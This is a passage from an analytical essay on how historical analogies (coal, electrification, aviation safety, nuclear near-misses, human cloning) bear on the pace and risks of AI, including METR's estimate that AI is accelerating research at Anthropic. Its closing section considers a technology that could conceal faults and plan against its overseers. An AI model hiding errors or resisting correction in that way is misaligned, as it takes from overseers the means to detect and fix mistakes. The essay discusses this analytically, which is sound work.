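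His calculation counters the argument about surprise, because it shows that people today have better reason to be astonished by a forecast of 20 percent growth than people in 1750 had to be astonished by a forecast of 1 percent. But it doesn't address the argument that the loop would speed up growth, which depends on what AI would do, not on the size of an earlier jump.

The Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, points out that Britain's total output grew by 2.3 percent a year in its strongest period, about the same as America's 2.2 percent between 2000 and 2025. The Industrial Revolution is therefore not a precedent for 20 percent growth at the frontier.

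### Replacing land

It is more useful to ask what made growth speed up during the Industrial Revolution. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, 2025) emphasises land, which people could not increase. It estimates how English wages, population, capital and land rents moved together over six centuries. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, a sign that productivity was not growing. Productivity then improved for two centuries, and around 1800 growth accelerated, with wages rising more in the next 60 years than in the previous 200.

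Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750. In the old economy, this would have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply. Instead, rents stayed nearly flat, which suggests production had come to depend much less on land.

Coal is the most likely reason. Before steam power, most energy came from land, as firewood or as food for people and animals, but a coal mine takes up very little land. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, replacing coal with firewood would have required woodland about one and a half times the area of England and Wales. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being near a coalfield accounted for much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750.

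Labour now limits growth as land once did. Firms can build more machines but not more people, so an AI that replaced workers might free the economy from its dependence on labour, as coal freed it from its dependence on land. This analogy is closer than a comparison of growth rates because it concerns the cause of growth. For the analogy to hold, AI would have to become a large part of the economy, and the whole chain that produces it, from chip design to power stations, would have to need very little human work. If every data centre still needed electricians and construction workers, the supply of AI would still depend on the supply of people. Labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s, and nobody has seriously estimated labour's share within AI's own supply chain.

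The comparison with land also supports those who expect bottlenecks. When coal removed one limit, growth in income per person rose to about 1 percent a year but no higher, because other limits remained. If an economy no longer depended on human labour, its growth might likewise speed up until it ran short of energy, minerals or building sites. Its growth rate could still end up much higher than today's, since factories can produce robots and chips far faster than families can raise children.

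### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The loop might begin in AI research, where most of the work happens on computers. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, through about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

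The true figure could be much lower. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The benchmarks also cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of them. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

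AI may be speeding up research work more than it speeds up overall progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI assistance does not directly give a company more chips or data, and that each extra hour of research tends to yield less than the one before. If progress rose with the square root of research effort, for example, doubling the pace would take four times the effort.

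*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it set at twice the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

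A single doubling of research speed cannot show that the speedup will compound. In Kremer's equation each doubling brings the next one sooner, whereas a useful tool might make research twice as fast without speeding it up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers see "signs of life".

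Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

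By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases," The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or AI may have helped with releases without yet affecting the index. An executive's remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measurement, particularly when rivals are making similar claims.

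AI research is probably one of the easier activities to speed up, since models are strongest at programming and many results are quick to test. The rest of the economy contains many more tasks that AI cannot yet do. Even AI research depends on computing power. Running ten times as many automated researchers takes roughly ten times as many chips, unless each one comes to need less computing power, and people still build the chip factories.

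## Will AI spread as slowly as electricity did?

Faster AI research changes little outside the laboratory until people use the results. Economists call this stage diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, and it has often taken decades. People who expect AI to spread slowly usually cite electricity, and many draw on "The Dynamo and the Computer", a short 1990 paper by the Stanford economist Paul David.

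In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David's explanation, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), was that the microprocessor was only about twenty years old. Twenty years after the first practical light bulbs, electricity had not done much for productivity either.

### How factories went electric

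Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, and factories probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. Motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1919. The figures below come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

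| Year | Electric share of factory power, United States |
|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5 percent |
| 1899 | about 5 percent |
| 1904 | 11 percent |
| 1919 | just over 50 percent |
| 1929 | nearly 80 percent |

Homes were no faster. At the turn of the century only 3 percent of them had electric light.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors had to replace. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so they had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

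Factory owners replaced this system in three stages:

1. They swapped the steam engine for a large electric motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft.
3. They gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

The third stage, unit drive, brought the largest gains. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with the machines arranged in the order the work passed through them. Managers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

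For about three decades before the end of the First World War, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital it used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so something must have been affecting almost all of them. According to Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in ten years. During the fall, owners who added motors to their old shafts had been paying for more equipment without producing much more.

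Factory owners waited so long mainly because it made no sense to scrap plants that were still profitable. Electricity from the regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until 1914 to 1917. And architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories, which they could do only by building them. Buteau notes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's 1990 paper, that the new designs spread fastest in growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery, where firms were building new plants anyway.

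Rising wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the boom in the 1920s. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and David and Wright's figures show that industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more from each worker just as the new factories made this possible. If labour had been cheaper, they might have waited longer to build those factories.

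American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, which made David look prescient. He calculated that the share of factory power from motors attached to machines rose by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, and that computers' share of the services American businesses got from their equipment rose by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. More careful than many who cite him, he warned that such a match was probably a coincidence, and that nobody could predict the future path of computers from the history of the dynamo, because it depended on decisions people had yet to make. In Mary Hesse's terms, the matching growth rates are a horizontal similarity. The useful part of the analogy is the vertical relation, in which gains came only after people had redesigned their work.

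### Newer technologies have arrived sooner

Electricity is only one case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used two centuries of data from 166 countries to measure how long 15 technologies took to spread. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived sooner.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this work to 31 technologies. Some of their average lags are:

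| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The trend is probably real, but the table exaggerates it. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 could not show a lag of forty years, however slowly it spread. 4G was also an upgrade to mobile networks that most countries already had. Solar power and electric cars had lags about as long as those of nineteenth-century inventions, which suggests that lags have shortened mostly for digital technologies that can run on existing equipment.

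AI chatbots have spread extremely quickly. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release in November 2022, because people could use it on the phones and computers they already owned.

These lags measure when a technology first arrives, not how much people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) measures the two separately. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted computers only 11 years after the United States. But Vietnam trailed the United States in its use of computers by more than Indonesia trailed Britain in its use of ships. Across 25 technologies, poor countries caught up in arrival times but fell further behind in use. In the paper's model, these two trends account for 80 percent of the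 growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

In David's history of the dynamo, electric motors reached American factories within a few years of the first power stations, but factories took another four decades to learn to use them well. AI's rapid arrival therefore does not show that it will avoid a similar delay.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor turned this history into a general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will depend on institutions as earlier technologies' effects did. Their argument about speed runs roughly as follows:

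1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion follows as people adopt the products and organisations adapt to them. Each stage has its own pace.
2. A model can do well on a test long before anyone can build a reliable product from it. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.
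3. Products improve through use, but people cannot use them widely until they are reliable. Self-driving cars took decades to develop.
4. Where mistakes are dangerous, safety slows adoption further. Elsewhere organisations have to change how they work, and sometimes governments have to change the law.
5. AI will therefore take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly.

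Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. An AI with a brilliant idea for a drug still needs a laboratory, trial volunteers and a regulator's approval. In slides for a talk on their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts medical research, which is held back by what nobody yet knows, with chess, where people lose to machines because they cannot calculate as far ahead. He thinks most tasks are not like chess.

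Mathematics turned out to be more like chess than many mathematicians expected. The results of 2026 still fit fairly well with the distinction between tasks that need only thought and tasks that also need experiments, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory. It is less clear how many other tasks need only thought.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined most work. Programming has already moved in this direction at companies such as Google DeepMind. People who supervise AI, such as a radiologist who signs its reports, stay in control only if they can tell when it is wrong.

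*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the name fits, citing an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe future AI systems that chief executives could rely on for most or all of their big decisions. Steam engines and power stations did not give business advice. An executive who always followed an AI's advice would have only nominal control.

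### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

Readers often took Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to mean that little would change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) replies that normal technologies can be highly disruptive and that their social effects are hard to foresee. It gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted AI's technical progress up to 2026 with what Narayanan and Kapoor call eerie accuracy, but whose predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong.

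They do not claim that AI will stop improving, either, and the essay describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025. They write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity.

This limits how far their work can support the coexistence pattern. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so they see no need to plan for it. For a reader who thinks AI may one day reason much better than people, they offer a forecast for the decades before that, but not for what happens afterwards.

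Their guide summarizes the thesis as the claim that a long chain of causal steps separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many of them. They say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power are outside the AI and better technical design cannot remove them. They are expanding the argument into a book, planned for 2027.

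*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that adoption is often slow and that test scores can mislead, but objects that the essay uses these points to play down AI's impact. The guide partly answers this objection by saying that normal technologies can have large and surprising effects. But "normal" still sounds reassuring, and many people who repeat the slogan leave out the admission about what comes later.

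### Adoption in late 2026

About four years after ChatGPT's release, a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) reports that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

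AI is spreading much faster than electricity did at the same age. In late 1886, about five years after Edison's first central stations, 250 of Frank Sprague's motors were running across the United States. They were the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower.

The effects on business are harder to see. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. If most firms had reorganised around AI, that share would probably have risen, although the effect could be growing within the 37 percent, and competition may lead firms to pass some of the gains on to customers. In his slides, Narayanan cited estimates that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

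Anthropic's sales, by contrast, have grown quickly. Its revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed, though, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

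AI companies' sales can grow quickly even while businesses are slow to reorganise around AI. Suppose 25 out of 100 firms use AI, and each raises its annual spending on it from $1,000 to $12,000. The AI company's revenue grows twelvefold without any new customers, and the other 75 firms carry on as before. Percentage growth can also be high because revenue started small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, equal to a little over 0.2 percent of American GDP.

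The same thing happened with electric motors. In 1889, electric motors in American factories had a total capacity of a little over 15,000 horsepower. By 1899 they had nearly 500,000, based on Devine's total for all factory power and David's figure of 5 percent for the motors' share. Capacity had grown about thirtyfold in ten years, but 95 percent of factory power still came from other sources.

The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that firms reorganise slowly around new technology, but gives less support to their view of early adoption, which has been very fast. This evidence comes from a period when AI could not yet do most whole jobs. It shows how quickly firms adopt a tool that people must learn to use and check, and may be a much weaker guide to how quickly they would adopt AI that could do the learning and checking itself.

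### Could AI do the reorganising?

An electric motor could not design the factory it ran in. People had to invent the single-storey layout, teach it to one another and persuade owners to pay for it. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work, and this is the main objection to predicting AI's spread from electricity's. The causes of delay in the dynamo's case would not all respond in the same way:

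| Why factories were slow to go electric | Could capable AI shorten this delay? |
|---|---|
| Engineers and architects had to learn new designs | Mostly, since one AI can learn a method and its owner can copy it |
| Managers had to work out new layouts and routines | Mostly, if the AI can plan them and handle the details |
| Owners did not want to scrap plants that still worked | Partly, since new firms have no old plants to protect |
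| Utilities had to build power stations and lines | Partly, since AI can plan them but crews must still build them |
| Utilities needed political changes to serve whole regions | Only a little, since governments set the pace |

AI could spread mainly through new firms replacing old ones. Electric factories spread fastest where businesses were building from scratch, and a company that relied on AI from its first day would have no old routines to unlearn. If it could offer accounting or software design for a tenth of the price, customers might switch to it long before established firms had finished retraining their staff.

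New competitors may be especially important for changing office work. As Buteau explains, David noted that factories eventually wear out and have to be rebuilt, while old ways of handling information never wear out. A firm can keep using an inefficient filing system for as long as it stays in business, so without new competitors, offices could change even more slowly than factories did.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI. Law, construction, trust and real-world testing all take time, and more intelligence does not make concrete set faster or show doctors what a drug does to patients after ten years. Genetically modified crops, for example, take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO. An AI might shorten the research, but the plants would still need seasons to grow, and regulators would still want to see the results.

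Some of these limits are more flexible than others. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80 percent of the cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. A government that feared falling behind its rivals could likewise relax its rules on AI. People can also quickly come to trust a technology if it is cheap and convenient, as bank customers did with banking by phone. Construction and long medical trials are harder to speed up.

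A simple calculation shows how much the mix matters. Suppose a change in some industry would normally take 40 years, of which people would spend 30 learning, planning and coordinating, and 10 building and testing. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and left the second alone, the change would take

30/10 + 10 = 13 years

If each part took 20 years and AI cut the first to two, the whole change would take 22 years. However capable the AI became, the total could never fall below the time needed for building and testing. These numbers are made up, and the two parts would overlap in practice, but the example suggests that hospitals and power grids would change much later than software firms and consultancies. In purely digital work, where customers can try a service in minutes and nobody has to build anything physical, the second part might take only months.

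Some of AI's effects would not depend on wide adoption. AI could speed up its own development inside a few companies while most offices still use it for tasks like drafting emails. A model that its developers could not control would be a problem for everyone, including people who had never used it. The history of factory motors is no guide to these cases, because electric motors had little effect on factories that had not installed them.

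### The speed of change and its outcome

The electricity case is good evidence that people can take decades to make full use of a powerful technology, but much weaker evidence about what happens once they do. Factory owners kept their steam engines and shafts for forty years, but electric motors eventually replaced most of that equipment. Hand-loom weavers also lost their trade, even though power looms spread slowly at first.

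AI could spread slowly and still lead to very different outcomes. People might end up supervising AI in secure jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in the world they describe. Or AI might take over one task after another until employers no longer needed supervisors. Adoption figures could be the same in both cases for most of the transition. The outcome would depend on whether people still did some work better or more cheaply than AI, and whether they could still judge what it did.

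A slower pace can affect the outcome by giving people time to respond. If change takes forty years instead of five, voters have time to tax the owners of the machines, workers can retire instead of losing their jobs, and regulators can learn from early accidents. But the extra time helps only if people use it while they still have the power to act, and a slow, comfortable transition may give them little reason to do so.

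## Have societies always learned to live with dangerous technologies?

Extra time helps only if people can learn from what goes wrong, and optimists point out that so far they always have. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past change was a complete break with what came before, because "disruptive shifts eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". He lists seven that came close: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the spread of crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet.

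Two of these are not technologies, and "governable" is a low standard. After 1492, diseases from across the Atlantic killed most people in the Americas. Makrehchi says states and markets absorbed the change, but in much of the Americas those states belonged to the conquerors.

He expects audits, liability and other familiar tools to work for most uses of AI, such as coding assistants and customer service, but thinks its rare worst outcomes might not fit the pattern. The histories of flying and nuclear weapons suggest why those outcomes could differ from most uses.

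### How flying became safe

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk of dying each time a passenger boards a commercial flight. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide figures:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
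| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of flying has roughly halved every decade. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, better training and the work of regulators and accident investigators, though the study measured the trend without testing explanations for it.

An air crash is a disaster for the people on board, but everyone else survives to learn from it. Investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, work out what failed, and recommend changes to manufacturers, airlines and regulators. Millions of flights then follow the new rules, and later accidents show whether the changes worked.

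Aviation has plenty of accidents to learn from. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, 241 of them on one Air India flight. More people died than in 2024, but the rate of fatal accidents has fallen from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

The system works even though countries run it unevenly. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, obliges them to investigate accidents, but IATA found that they had completed only 63 percent of reports from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, the figure was 19 percent. Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States did best, at 81 percent, yet their accident rate is well above the world average. One reason completion rates and accident rates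 aren't more closely linked may be that a good report helps airlines everywhere, including in countries that investigate badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary safety measures is appropriate for a technology like this one, which fails often enough for people to learn from its failures and never so badly that they can't apply what they learned.

### Nuclear weapons

Countries have had to rely on deterrence, treaties and foresight to prevent nuclear wars, because they cannot fight a series of them and improve the rules after each one.

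Living with nuclear weapons has in some ways gone better than people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today. It estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s. Bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make in secret, and many countries have relied on American protection instead of building their own.

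The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also helped. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers that joined promise to pursue disarmament. But in May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement, as the previous two had. SIPRI expects the number of warheads to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster.

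Luck probably helped as well. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger*, their aggressive tactics blinded and disoriented the commander, who panicked and nearly launched the torpedo. Historians usually credit the officer Vasily Arkhipov with stopping him, and the National Security Archive has released Arkhipov's recollections.

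Early on 9 November 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles at the United States. The aide then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software simulating a Soviet attack had somehow fed into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane, without Carter aboard, had already taken off.

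In June 1980, NORAD's computers began replacing some of the 0s with 2s in routine messages about the number of incoming missiles, apparently because a 46-cent chip had failed. Bomber crews started their engines, but radars and satellites showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. NORAD had launched fighters during a false alarm the year before, and it had learned something from that, since this time it launched none. False alarms therefore gave it some room for trial and error that a nuclear war would not have.

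But the learning was limited. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and advised him to be prepared for another false alert. Brown trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, because officers might have reacted differently if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

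### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since then. The chance of avoiding one for all 81 years would be

0.99^81 ≈ 0.44

or 44 percent, so nobody should find it surprising that none happened. Other levels of risk give these results:

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
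|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent |
| 1 percent | 44 percent |
| 2 percent | 19 percent |
| 3.6 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.6 percent |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. By that standard, the record rules out only annual risks of nuclear war above about 3.6 percent. It does not rule out a risk of 3.5 percent, which would mean a nuclear war about once every 29 years on average.

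The record is also weak evidence about whether the risk is tolerable or alarming. The absence of a war so far is only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1 percent as with one of 1 percent, yet a 1 percent annual risk makes a war within the next century more likely than not. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a war in the next year at 1 in 83, or 1.2 percent.

The risk of nuclear war was not the same every year. Suppose it was 30 percent in 1962 and 0.3 percent in each of the other 80 years. The chance of no war would then be about 55 percent, so the absence of war is consistent with even a very dangerous crisis. These figures are made up, but they show why the documents about B-59 and NORAD are better evidence than another year or two without war. The documents show how the safeguards worked, which we can't learn by counting the years without war.

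### Do survivors see a fair sample?

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. ("Anthropic" refers to the existence of observers, not the AI company.) The paper covers natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but the same worry applies to any record of dangers that people have survived.

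In one example, there is a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period of history, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Humanity can get through a period either because there is no eruption (50 percent) or because people survive one (5 percent). Survivors looking back would therefore find eruptions in only 5 of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11, when the true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

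Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that survivors should raise their estimates. Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods. If the true chance is 1 in 11 per period, the probability of exactly one eruption is about 39 percent. If the true chance is 1 in 2, it is about 0.5 percent. People had a 10 percent chance of surviving that eruption in either case, so their survival does not favour either rate. Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

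The original argument leaves out how unlikely survivors would be if eruptions were common. If each period had a 50 percent chance of an eruption, humanity would survive 11 periods about once in 700 tries. Long survival is therefore evidence that the danger is low, and Thomas shows that this cancels out the bias that Ćirković and colleagues identified.

Thomas also imagines a scientist on Mars who studies Earth's geological record. No volcano on Earth could have prevented her from existing, so she has no reason to correct for the shadow. People on Earth have essentially the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate. He admits that philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance, so the dispute may continue.

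The shadow would be small for nuclear war anyway, because most such wars would probably leave survivors to record them, so the 3.6 percent limit needs little or no correction. But Thomas's argument applies to dangers that existed throughout the record. Nobody has yet lived with a superintelligence, so humanity's long survival is not evidence that one would be safe.

### Technologies that people held back

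Societies have sometimes avoided a danger by not developing the technology. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and dozens of countries went on to ban the cloning of human babies. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, and the obstacles are probably not only technical, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

Holding back from human cloning was easy because few people wanted it. A cloned baby would give an army or a company no obvious advantage, and most people found the idea repugnant. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone trying to clone people would have risked many failed pregnancies and sick children. The work also required rare skills, and scientists who tried it openly would have lost their jobs and funding.

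A single person can still break such a rule. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which he had created despite a broad consensus among researchers against doing so. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment weakened the consensus less than it might have, because others had little to gain by copying him.

Governments have found restraint harder when they feared a rival. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspection system.

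The incentives to develop AI are closer to those for weapons than to those for cloning, since companies expect large profits and governments fear falling behind. The most advanced models need large data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily than a germ laboratory. But once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it like any other file. Makrehchi therefore thinks governments can borrow audits, incident reports and export controls from nuclear policy, but that nuclear-style treaties may be too slow.

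### Tooze on the Manhattan Project

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) worries about a different bias, which affects the analogies people choose. He argues that when people face uncertainty, they reach for a historical story with a reassuring ending, and often leave the ending unstated, which makes it more consoling. People who warn of a new fascism are invoking an enemy that lost. Those who compare AI with the nuclear arms race have in mind a race that the superpowers survived, and they talk more about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima.

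He thinks money makes AI different from the Manhattan Project. The government could have cancelled the bomb without causing a stock market crash, but he says today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report of an estimate that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly 1 percent of a single year's output at the time.

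The money at stake is a serious obstacle to slowing AI down, but financial interests have delayed safety rules before without preventing them forever. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, when doctors were already warning about lead poisoning, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. People could eventually correct that mistake because lead harmed them gradually and the companies selling it had no way to permanently stop governments from banning it.

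Tooze's complaint about happy endings doesn't apply to everyone who uses historical analogies, either. People who compare workers with horses usually mean to alarm. In Foreign Policy, Chakravorti (2026) recommended comparing AI with nuclear weapons instead of electricity because AI and nuclear weapons share dangers. Tooze also grants that a consoling story can rally people to a fight they might win.

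His contrast with the Manhattan Project is a good example of using a precedent selectively, because it tests a single cause, the financing. People can test other parts of the history in the same way. The lesson that officers should check an automated warning against independent evidence doesn't depend on who paid for NORAD's computers. Accident reports could make medical AI safer for the same reason they made planes safer, provided its mistakes harm a limited number of patients and doctors can trace them.

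### When the technology can resist correction

These successes were possible because the technology did not plan or adapt against the people overseeing it, and because people could correct their mistakes.

In 1980 a faulty NORAD computer reported a false count of missiles. Officers discovered the error by comparing the count with data from systems that didn't have the fault. This worked because the computer did not alter the satellite data to match its false count. Likewise, an inspector can find a crack in an aircraft wing because the wing does nothing to conceal it.

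People have often used technology against their overseers, as hijackers and the Soviet weapons scientists did. But hijackers were no more intelligent than the people trying to stop them, and airports could study their methods and respond. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics without any plan, and as a result some drugs are gradually becoming ineffective. So the first condition has sometimes been only partly met, though no technology has yet out-thought its overseers.

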